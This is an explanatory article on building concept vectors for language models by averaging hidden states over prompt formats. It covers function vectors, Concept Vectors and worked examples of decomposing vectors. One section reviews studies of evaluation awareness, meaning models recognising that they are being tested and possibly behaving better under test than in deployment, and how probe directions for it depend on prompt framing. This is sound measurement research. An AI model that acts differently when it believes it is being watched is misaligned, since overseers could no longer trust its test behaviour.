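# Averaging hidden states over several prompt formats to represent a concept in a language model

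## Why a concept is read from more than one prompt

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent a concept inside a language model. The concept may be a thing such as bread, an abstraction such as justice, or a relation such as the one between a word and its opposite. Researchers use these vectors to tell when a model is processing a concept, to compare concepts, and to steer the model, which means adding a vector to its internal numbers to see how the output changes.

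To get a vector for a concept, researchers have to put the concept into a prompt. Everything else in the prompt is the prompt format, which includes the wording, the layout, the language and usually a question or an instruction. A vector read from one prompt partly reflects that prompt's format, so many researchers put the concept into several formats and average the resulting vectors.

### Tokens, layers and directions

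Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from a Stanford course handout, the tokeniser for the language model BERT splits "kitten" into "kit" and "ten". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) examines. The list at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

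Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write out what layer ℓ does at the last token of a prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

Here **h** is the hidden state, the terms *a* are the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and MLP is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. A late hidden state is therefore a running sum of everything the earlier layers contributed. Many papers take their vectors from the last token because information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so only the last position can draw on the complete prompt.

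The idea that a concept might be a direction is older than today's language models. Word2Vec and similar methods gave every word one fixed vector, and arithmetic on these vectors reflected relationships between word meanings. In the standard example, repeated in *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), king − man + woman lands near queen, because the direction from man to king is roughly the same as the direction from woman to queen. Much current work on steering and alignment applies this idea to hidden states. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) states the premise that concepts correspond to stable directions that researchers can reliably manipulate, then questions what exactly they are moving when they do so.

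A language model's hidden state for a concept depends on the template, which is a fixed text with a slot for the concept, and on the read-out position, which is the place in the prompt where the hidden state is taken. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses the template "Tell me about {word}." *From Associations to Activations* (2026) includes the prompt "What is the meaning of the word {w}?" If the concept is "bread", the word comes fourth in the first template, after a request, and eighth in the second, after most of a question. A researcher can take the hidden state at "bread" itself or at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to start a general answer in the first case and a definition in the second. Two templates and two read-out positions therefore give four different hidden states per layer for one concept.

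### What a single hidden state mixes together

The hidden state read for a concept depends partly on the wording of the prompt. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) shows how to split the scores a model gives to possible next tokens into one contribution from each input token, plus a leftover term. In Lindsey's template, "Tell", "me" and "about" each contribute to the scores computed from the last hidden state, along with "bread".

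A word's hidden state also depends on its position in the prompt, so some of the difference between the hidden states for "bread" in fourth position and in eighth is unrelated to the concept of bread. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each hidden state into a global mean, a part that depends on the position, a part that depends on the text, and a remainder. It computes the positional part by averaging the hidden states of many different texts at the same position and subtracting the global mean. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) applies a similar split to more recent language models.

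The hidden state also holds the model's preparation for its next token, which is the part most easily mistaken for meaning. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave models short lists of worked examples (hot → cold, big → small) and summed the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. They used these sums, called function vectors, to represent the antonym relation, and added them to a new prompt whose query word was "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, the vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts, though meant to represent the same relation, raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts begin with a bracket. This is a single query at the layer where each vector worked best, so the sizes mean little, but the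 bracket result is hard to explain unless the vector also carried the prompt's answer format.

A hidden state can also track the surface of the input more than one would guess. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) took the main axis along which a model's hidden states varied over a set of short moral scenarios, and split the scenarios into two groups by their position on it. A simple classifier could predict the groups from the input embeddings, which represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. An axis that seems to reflect the model's computation may therefore be recoverable from the words alone.

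*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much of the variance in a word's vectors across different sentences could be explained by one fixed vector per word. On average, the fixed vector explained no more than 5% in any layer of ELMo, BERT or GPT-2. These models are small by present standards, and some of the unexplained variance surely reflects meaning, since a word's sense shifts from sentence to sentence. Even so, a single hidden state is a poor sample of what stays constant across contexts.

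The property researchers would like to have instead is conceptual invariance, which Opiełka and colleagues define in their 2025 paper. Let *x* be an input that expresses a concept, let *T* be a set of changes to the input that preserve the concept's meaning (another language, another format, another modality), and let *f* be the network's encoding. The encoding is invariant if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } t \in T.$$

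We should not expect whole hidden states to satisfy this definition, because a model that must answer one prompt with the word "cold" and another with the letter B cannot finish both in the same state. The definition becomes useful when *f* is part of the state or something a researcher computes from it, and averaging over formats is one attempt to compute such an *f*. An *f* that gives the same vector for every concept would also satisfy the equation, so an invariant representation must keep different concepts apart as well. Opiełka and colleagues examine both invariance across formats and separation between concepts.

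How much a concept's vector changes with the prompt format seems to depend on the method and the model. In the 2026 paper, function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, reports directions that stay well aligned across templates.

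### Three different averages

"Averaged" can mean three things in a methods section, and only one of them is an average over prompt formats.

An average over tokens pools several positions within one prompt. Researchers often do this for convenience, since a word like "kaleidoscopes" may take up several tokens and they want one vector. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) averages over the word's tokens, and *Detecting the Disturbance* averages over all the tokens of the prompt. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that the mean over the tokens a model generates captures meaning better than any individual token does, so pooling can also improve the representation. But all the tokens come from the same prompt, so its format still affects the mean.

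Averaging over items means keeping the prompt format fixed and changing the examples. For each concept in each format, Opiełka and colleagues took the mean over 50 prompts with the same layout but different word pairs. This dilutes individual words such as "hot", "cold" and "salty" and keeps the relation that the pairs share. It also keeps anything else that all 50 prompts have in common, such as the bracket in the multiple-choice set, and adding more prompts in that format would not weaken the bracket. *Detecting the Disturbance* also averages over items in one of its data sets, where it subtracts the mean of 20 sentences with a contrasting concept from the mean of 20 sentences with the concept. It has already pooled the tokens of each sentence, so the resulting vector averages over both tokens and sentences.

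An average over formats keeps the concept and changes the prompt around it. If **h**(*c*, *f*) is the vector for concept *c* in format *f*, and there are *F* formats, the format-averaged vector is

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}(c) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \mathbf{h}(c, f).$$

In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues used seven concepts in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice), with 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in all. The antonym relation therefore had 150 prompts. Averaging over the prompts in each format gives three vectors for the relation, which Opiełka and colleagues kept separate so they could compare them. The mean of the three would be a format-averaged vector.

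Averages over natural sentences fall in between. One method in *From Associations to Activations* averages a word's hidden states over 50 sentences that contain it, drawn from C4, a large collection of web text. The wording, the topic and the word's position vary from sentence to sentence, but this variation isn't designed. Format averaging developed from this procedure.

### Where the practice comes from

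When models such as BERT replaced Word2Vec, a word went from having one fixed vector to having a different one in every sentence. This was an improvement for most purposes, since "run" in a park and "run" on a computer ought to differ, but it left researchers without a single vector to study for each word. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) made one by averaging a word's contextual vectors. They treated pooling over a word's tokens and pooling over its contexts as separate operations. For the context, they compared giving the model the bare word with giving it sentences sampled from a corpus.

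The sampled sentences did much better, and taking the plain mean worked better than taking the minimum or maximum of each number. Using more sentences raised the correlation between the 12-layer BERT's vectors and human similarity ratings of verb pairs, from 0.30 with 10,000 sentences in total (about five per word) to 0.39 with a million. The best layer also changed, from the first to the fourth. Bommasani and colleagues interpret this as noise reduction, since hidden states in later layers vary more from context to context and so more contexts are needed to isolate the part that belongs to the word.

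Averaging over hand-written templates became familiar through CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues classified images by comparing each one with the names of the possible classes. Bare names worked poorly because some were ambiguous and because single words were rare among the captions CLIP had learned from. The benchmark ImageNet, for example, contains both the bird and the machine called "crane", and "boxer" in a set of pet photographs means a dog. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added a further 3.5% over that single template. Averaging adds no computation when the classifier is in use, because it stores one vector per class either way. Researchers still average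 templates. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) uses eight for each data set, including "a bad photo of the [CLASS]." and "a [CLASS] in a video game."

The CLIP result is good evidence that averaging over templates helps a classifier, but weaker evidence that the average isolates a concept. All those templates describe pictures, so their average is biased towards pictures. That bias helps a system that compares text with pictures, but it is contamination for someone who wants to extract the concept of a crane itself from a language model.

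### Reading a concept from one template

Much recent work on language models uses a single prompt format instead of averaging over several. Lindsey, at the AI company Anthropic, studied whether a model can notice a concept that an experimenter has added to its hidden states. For each of 50 words, he filled in "Tell me about {word}.", took the hidden state at the token just before the model's reply, and subtracted the mean over 100 other words in the same template. This subtraction, called centring, removes whatever the template adds to every word alike. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), use the same method for 500 concepts. They vary the dialogue format and use seven versions of the question put to the model, but all the vectors they inject come from that one template. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a preprint, also uses only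 one template, "Here is a word:" followed by the word.

Reading a concept from a single prompt, such as "Tell me about bread.", takes little compute and treats every concept the same way. Lindsey also found it effective across models, meaning that adding the vector with enough strength made the model talk about the word. But at the end of that prompt the model is about to talk about bread, and the vector may capture that readiness along with the concept. Lindsey tested a similar concern by changing the test question so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about a concept of its choice. Claude Opus 4.1 reported the added concept in 18% of 50 trials, compared with about 20% before, so it was probably not claiming a detection just so it could mention the word. A single template still cannot show whether the vector represents bread or bread as a topic to be explained.

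Averaging over several prompts may not isolate a concept, because whatever the prompts share also survives the average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a preprint, stores one direction for each concept, averaged over many texts that naturally lead up to it. The texts vary widely, but they all stop where the concept is about to appear, so the average describes a model that is about to write the word. The same problem arises if a researcher averages the hidden states at the end of "Tell me about bread.", "What is the meaning of the word bread?" and "Explain bread to me." The differences in wording partly cancel, but the model's readiness to explain bread remains. Centring does not remove it, because being ready to explain bread differs from being ready to explain dust. Anyone who builds such a vector, or judges a paper that relies on one, needs to check whether the average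 isolates the concept or only what the chosen prompts share.

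## How much the prompt format changes the vector

Averaging over prompt formats is worthwhile only if a concept's vector changes with the format. Two studies from 2026 found that changing the format usually altered the vector far more than changing the examples did. Noël (2026), in the preprint *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, rewrote the prompts behind a direction meant to show whether a model recognises a test. Opiełka and colleagues, in a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared vectors for word relations across question types and languages.

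### A direction for recognising a test

Some language models can tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than afterwards. Asking a model whether it is being tested hints that it might be, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the ability in the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B instead.

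One study used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with one answer that implies a test and one that doesn't. It gave the model every question with each answer in turn and recorded the hidden state at the answer letter. It then computed a direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for the two kinds of answer. To score a new prompt, it took the dot product of each token's hidden state with this direction and averaged the results.

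The usual measure of such a direction is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Chance is about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances, the direction got 0.816 and random directions got 0.517.

Other researchers then used the method to study whether larger models are better at recognising tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, that the score rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026) found no such consistent rise in a workshop paper on 11 models, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 for the 2-billion-parameter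 model to 0.586 for the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen 2.5, it went up and down as size increased.

The method doesn't determine how a prompt should announce a test, so Noël wrote six short texts, or framings, that place the model in an evaluation and six that place it in ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a trial under an oversight team and includes the sentence "Supervisors are observing this session as it happens." Others involve a benchmark, a certification or a leaderboard. The ordinary-use framings include a private chat, a production service that an application calls, and an agent partway through a job.

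Noël put each framing around the same task texts, byte for byte, and paired every evaluation framing with every deployment framing. Each of the 36 pairs counts as one prompt format and gives one difference-of-means direction per layer. The task texts are the same on both sides of the subtraction, so two directions can differ only because of their framings. Noël compared the directions in ten open-weight models from four families, ranging from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

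### How far apart the directions are

Noël measured how similar two directions are by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, each using a different half of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. These directions are not interchangeable, but they are more similar than two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

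About 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all the pairs, 39.9% is specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% is specific to the deployment framing. These shares suggest that the average cosine Noël reports, 0.3749, overstates how well independently written prompts would agree. Each of the 36 directions is compared with 35 others, ten of which share one of its two framings. Two directions that share neither framing are alike only through the common 27.3%, so their cosine should be about 0.27. The same arithmetic over all 35 comparisons gives 0.375, which matches the reported average.

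Using more task texts would not help. A single task text already gives a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set, because the task text appears on both sides and mostly cancels, leaving the framings. The items in the question set that Manek released vary in wording, and Noël found that a direction from one item has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, while directions from two halves of the set have a cosine of 0.931 with each other. A researcher with a set like that does need many items, but they give a stable direction only for that prompt format.

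The result is much the same when the hidden states are read at the last token alone. Noël averaged them over nearly all the tokens of the prompt, including the words that differ between framings. At the last token, directions from different pairs have a cosine of 0.3520, and directions from the same pair have a cosine of 0.9835.

A better objection is that the framings differ in meaning as well as wording. A leaderboard is a different kind of test from a trial under supervision, and a private conversation differs from a request to a production service in many ways besides the absence of a test. Some of the 71% specific to particular framings may therefore reflect real differences between situations. Paraphrases of a single framing would probably give more similar directions. But whether the cause is wording or meaning, a direction that mainly reflects supervision is the wrong vector for "being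 tested" in general.

### Opposite trends in the same models

Noël then scored the 36 directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, using the four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. For each pair of framings, Noël calculated the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size. The three pairs below all use the oversight framing and differ only in the deployment framing.

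| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first deployment framing would conclude that larger models are better at recognising tests, while one who chose the third would conclude that they are worse. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations are positive and 15 are negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Every framing, whether evaluation or deployment, gives a positive correlation in some pairs and a negative one in others.

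With only four models per correlation, the signs could be noise. Noël concedes that if they were, there would still be a 0.83 probability of all six evaluation framings showing both signs. Splitting the 400 prompts in half and fitting each pair's trend separately on each half gives stronger evidence. The two sets of slopes have a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The trend therefore depends far more on the framings than on which prompts are in the scoring set.

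This doesn't mean that any one trend reflects a real effect of model size. The correlation of −0.82 in the table comes entirely from the smallest model, because the other three models' scores differ by only 0.002. Noël also tested two other model families. Across six sizes of Qwen3, the correlations range from −0.62 to almost +1, and 67% are positive. Across four sizes of OLMo-2, which comes from a different developer, they range from −0.84 to almost +1, and 83% are positive. Most trends are positive in all three families, but even in OLMo-2, a researcher who tested only one pair of framings would get a negative trend about one time in six.

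The ranking of the models also changes with the pair of framings. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model scores highest under 11 pairs, and the largest under 14. Noël estimates that consistent differences between these models explain only 0.8% of the variance in the score, and derives a formula for the number of framings needed for a reliable comparison.

Noël concludes that the choice of prompts explains why Chaudhary and colleagues disagree with Manek, since both published trends lie within the range that the 36 pairs produce. I think this conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports.

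The range shows that framings can produce either sign. But the choice of questions can't explain the difference between the two studies, because both built their directions from the same 203 questions by Nguyen and colleagues.

The choice of models is a more likely cause of the difference between the two studies. Their main analyses share only the Gemma and Llama families, and use different generations of each. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis because its results looked anomalous, and they suspected that the models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that the score doesn't rise with model size in Qwen 2.5, and Manek found the same. Both studies also found that the best layer of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is near the very start of the network. The two studies therefore broadly agree where they used the same questions on the same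 models.

The prompt format may still contribute in other ways. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three versions of the markers that structure a chat, and the default version gave substantially higher scores than the other two. Noël found two prompt layouts in Manek's released code and no record of which one produced the published numbers. Neither trend can safely be treated as a general claim about model size until someone repeats it with other prompts.

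### How function vectors and Concept Vectors differ

Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each prompt gives examples of one relation and then a query word. Open-ended prompts have five examples, in English or in another language, and the model must supply the answer. Multiple-choice prompts have three examples with four lettered options each, and the model must pick a letter. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

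The study compares two kinds of vector. Both are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token, but the researchers choose the heads differently for each. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) chose the heads that contribute most to producing the right answer, and called the sum a function vector. Finding these heads requires patching, or replacing part of the model's internal state during a run. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) describe much the same procedure, which works as follows for antonyms.

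1. Run the model on normal prompts (hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?) and record the mean output of each attention head.
2. Make corrupted prompts in which the examples no longer follow the relation (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?). The model now has little reason to answer "dirty".
3. Run a corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its mean from the normal prompts. Note how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
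4. Repeat this for every head and average the rise over many prompts and relations.
5. Take the heads with the largest average rise and add up their outputs.

The quantity in the third step is the causal indirect effect of a head *a*. If *p̃* is the corrupted prompt, *y* the right answer and *ā* the head's mean output on normal prompts, it is

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

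Todd and colleagues averaged each attention head's effect over open-ended English prompts, while Opiełka and colleagues averaged it over all three formats. Most heads had almost no effect, so a function vector needs only a few of them. Opiełka and colleagues used five for Llama 3.1 70B.

Opiełka and colleagues' alternative, Concept Vectors, uses heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same. To find these heads, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they made a table of the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They then made a second table for the same pairs, with a 1 if both prompts use the same relation and a 0 if they don't. An antonym prompt in English and a multiple-choice antonym prompt get a 1, while an antonym prompt and a synonym prompt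 get a 0 even if their layout is identical.

The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. It is high if prompts with the same relation tend to have the most similar outputs, and low if the head mostly groups prompts by format. The Concept Vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. This procedure does not test whether a head affects the model's answer.

The two procedures choose mostly different heads. In each of the four models, their top-five lists share no heads, and their top-20 lists share between zero and four. The heads they choose are in similar layers, though.

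### What happens to each vector when the format changes

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts cover seven relations. Function vectors from different question types are nearly orthogonal, even for the same relation. The vector for antonyms in multiple choice is therefore much closer to the one for plurals in multiple choice than to the one for antonyms in an open-ended prompt.

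Opiełka and colleagues found evidence against two simple explanations for why the function vectors differ by format. The first is that multiple-choice answers are letters, so the vectors might differ only because the model is about to produce a letter. But the vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was a word. The second is that some of the chosen heads are specific to multiple choice and could obscure a shared representation in the rest. But when the researchers kept only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, the vectors for the same relation were still nearly orthogonal across question types.

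The cosines can't rule out that the vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts share something about the relation, because the vectors weren't centred. Each one still contains whatever its format adds to every relation. An average cosine of 0.90 within a question type means that this common part makes up most of the vector, leaving about a tenth of its squared length to distinguish relations and individual prompts. Even if that tenth were identical in both question types, it would raise the cosine between them by only about 0.1.

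The patching results suggest that some useful information does carry over between formats. When Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average. Outputs from open-ended French prompts raised it by 41 points. Patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts raised it by only 1 or 2 points, perhaps because the right letter depends on the options in each prompt. The heads that mattered in these tests were again mostly function-vector heads, and never Concept Vector heads.

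Concept Vectors mainly group prompts by relation, but prompts of the same question type still have an average cosine similarity of 0.55, so the vectors keep some information about the format. Part of their advantage over function vectors on this measure comes from selection, because the researchers chose the attention heads that grouped prompts by relation across these same three formats. Steering is a fairer comparison because it uses new prompts and a different measure of success.

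### Steering with each vector

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix examples of two relations. A prompt might contain three pairs of English antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, then a query word. The model normally continues with a translation. They added a vector for the antonym relation to the hidden state at the last token and measured whether the English antonym became more likely.

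The earlier "salty" example comes from this test. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gives 49% probability to the first part of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added each vector.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
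| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carries both the relation and the language. All three Concept Vectors favour "sweet". The researchers tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts, so other relations may give less clear results.

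The wider results show the same trade-off. Function vectors gave larger gains than Concept Vectors when the vectors came from open-ended English prompts, which match the test prompts. With vectors from other formats, function vectors often lost much of their effect, especially with multiple choice, while Concept Vectors more often kept a smaller positive effect. Opiełka and colleagues also compared the full set of next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats, and found them more alike for Concept Vectors in all four models.

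Function vectors can encode general features of a prompt format. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations more likely, almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. They seem to encode "answer in a foreign language", while the prompt determines which language. Concept Vectors barely had this effect. In a separate test with Spanish word pairs, Concept Vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, so they are not tied to English words.

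However, adding a Concept Vector does almost nothing when the prompt contains no examples of the relation, while adding a function vector can make the model start the task without them. Concept Vectors appear to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains. They are therefore better suited to comparing relations across formats, while a function vector from a matching format is a better choice for making a model produce antonyms.

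### Whether the model represents the concept

If 36 pairs of framings give 36 different directions, as in Noël's results, a direction from one pair is a poor measure of evaluation awareness. The model may still represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, either in the part that all the directions share or in a form that a difference of means doesn't find. The scoring prompts add to the uncertainty, since Noël could tell the test prompts from the deployment prompts almost perfectly just by counting words.

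*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the purpose of a prompt from its format. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which served as casually worded tests. Devbunova trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of benchmark questions and ordinary requests, where purpose and format go together. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests and none of the casual test prompts. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to layout more than to style.

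Devbunova then trained a classifier on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. It labelled all the casual test prompts as tests, but only 7.2% of the rewritten user requests. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates the two purposes within each format. It is less clear whether this is evaluation awareness, because Devbunova checked the classifier on held-back prompts from the same sources as the training prompts. All the casual test prompts came from one dialogue benchmark, and a single model had rewritten all the user requests, so the classifier could have learned to recognise each of those two groups separately. Prompts from a source not used in training would have been a harder test.

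The evidence that something stays stable across formats is better for word relations, because Concept Vectors from three formats push the model towards the same answers. Opiełka and colleagues can't show that the model uses this information when it solves such a task normally, because their patching never picked out the Concept Vector heads. They suggest that these heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the Concept Vector heads may be a backup that the model doesn't need for ordinary prompts. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

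It is also uncertain how far the result extends. The study covers seven relations in models from two families and examines a few attention heads at the last token, where the model is about to answer. A vector for "bread" usually comes from a complete hidden state, which also includes contributions from all the other heads and layers. Neither study measured how much such a vector changes between "Tell me about bread." and "What is the meaning of the word bread?", so researchers who build such a vector have to measure the change themselves.

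## What averaging removes and what it keeps

Averaging over prompt formats weakens some parts of a concept's vector and leaves others untouched. To work out which, we can write the hidden state for concept *i* in prompt format *j* as a sum:

$$\mathbf{h}(i,j) = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{c}(i) + \mathbf{f}(j) + \mathbf{g}(i,j) + \text{noise}$$

The overall mean **m** is the same for every concept and format. The concept part **c**(*i*) is what a concept such as bread adds in every format, and the format offset **f**(*j*) is what a format such as "Tell me about {word}." adds to every concept. The concept-by-format interaction **g**(*i*, *j*) is specific to one combination of concept and format. For example, "Tell me about bread." might prepare the model to give a recipe, while the same request about justice prepares it to give a definition. Noise is the variation between individual prompts in one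 format, such as the different word pairs in Opiełka and colleagues' lists of examples.

A researcher can compute these parts from a crossed design, in which every concept appears in every format. The data then form a table with a row for each concept and a column for each format. The overall mean is the mean of the whole table. A concept part is the mean of its row minus the overall mean, and a format offset is the mean of its column minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains in a cell after subtracting these three parts and averaging out the noise.

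This split works for any table of hidden states, however complicated the network, because the interaction includes everything the other parts miss. It requires assumptions only when someone uses the table to predict what would happen in other formats. An interaction distorts the average only if it points in a direction other than the concept's own. For example, if one format doubles the strength of every concept part, the extra strength counts as interaction but doesn't distort the average, because it points along the concept's direction.

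### What is left in the mean

The mean over *k* formats is

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}(i) = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{c}(i) + \bar{\mathbf{f}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{g}(i,j) + \text{less noise}.$$

Averaging leaves the concept part and the overall mean unchanged. It replaces the offset of one format with the average offset of *k* formats, which may be just as large if the formats are similar.

If the interactions are independent across formats and have no preferred direction, averaging over *k* formats reduces their average squared length to 1/*k* of its original value. With *n* prompts per format, the noise falls to 1/(*nk*) by the same measure. Fifty prompts in a single format therefore cut the noise fiftyfold but leave the interaction at full size, which is why more task texts could not bring Noël's directions closer together.

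The average offset is easy to remove because it is the same for every concept. If we subtract the vector for dust from the vector for bread, and both are averages over the same formats, the overall mean and the offsets cancel. They also cancel if we centre the vectors by subtracting the mean over all concepts. When every concept appears in every format, centring within each format before averaging gives the same result as centring afterwards. If bread is missing from one format, the order matters, because bread's average contains a different mix of offsets from the mean we subtract from it.

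Centring also removes anything the concepts have in common. If the comparison words are all concrete nouns, the centred vector for bread loses much of whatever marks bread as a physical thing. This is no problem for telling bread from dust, but it matters for comparing bread with justice later.

Neither averaging nor centring removes what every format adds to one particular concept, such as the readiness to explain bread when all the formats ask for an explanation. This becomes part of the concept part, **c**(*i*), which is defined as whatever stays the same for a concept across the chosen formats and therefore always depends on that choice.

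### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state has three coordinates, one each for the concept, the format offset and the interaction. The overall mean and the noise are zero. Two concepts, sea and desert, appear in two formats.

| | Format A | Format B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | (1, 3, 0) | (1, −1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Desert | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Sea minus desert | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |

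The right answer is the concept axis, (1, 0, 0). The raw average for sea has a cosine of only 0.58 with this axis because the average offset remains. The offset also distorts comparisons between concepts. The two raw averages have a cosine of 0 with each other, although their concept parts are exact opposites. Subtracting one average from the other removes the offset and leaves (2, 0, 1), whose cosine with the concept axis is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

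Format A alone would have done better, since its contrast lies exactly on the axis, while Format B's has a cosine of 0.71 with it. Averaging helps when a researcher cannot tell which format is best, because it guards against relying on a poor one, but it does not beat the best format.

Now suppose that sea appears only in Format A and desert only in Format B. The contrast is (1, 3, 0) − (−1, −1, 0) = (2, 4, 0), and its cosine with the concept axis falls to 2/√20, or 0.45. Most of this vector is the difference between the formats, so adding it to a model's hidden states would mainly push the model towards Format A. Centring within each format doesn't help, because each format now contains only one concept, and subtracting the format's mean leaves nothing. Devbunova's benchmark questions and ordinary user requests had the same flaw until the rewritten requests and casual test prompts supplied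 the missing combinations of concept and format.

Centring the complete table gives (1, 0, 0.5) for sea and (−1, 0, −0.5) for desert. Desert had no interaction of its own, so its −0.5 came from sea's interaction. With a hundred concepts in the table, sea's interaction would shift each of the others by only a hundredth of its size, which is a good reason to centre over a large set.

The remaining 1 in the third coordinate of the contrast counts as interaction only because the example defines it that way. A researcher who had only Formats A and B would mistake it for part of the difference between sea and desert. A third format could reveal the mistake if sea's interaction there pointed in the opposite direction. But adding a format can also make the average worse. A third format that closely resembled Format B would raise the average interaction from 1 to 4/3 and lower the cosine from 0.89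 to 0.83.

### How much each extra format helps

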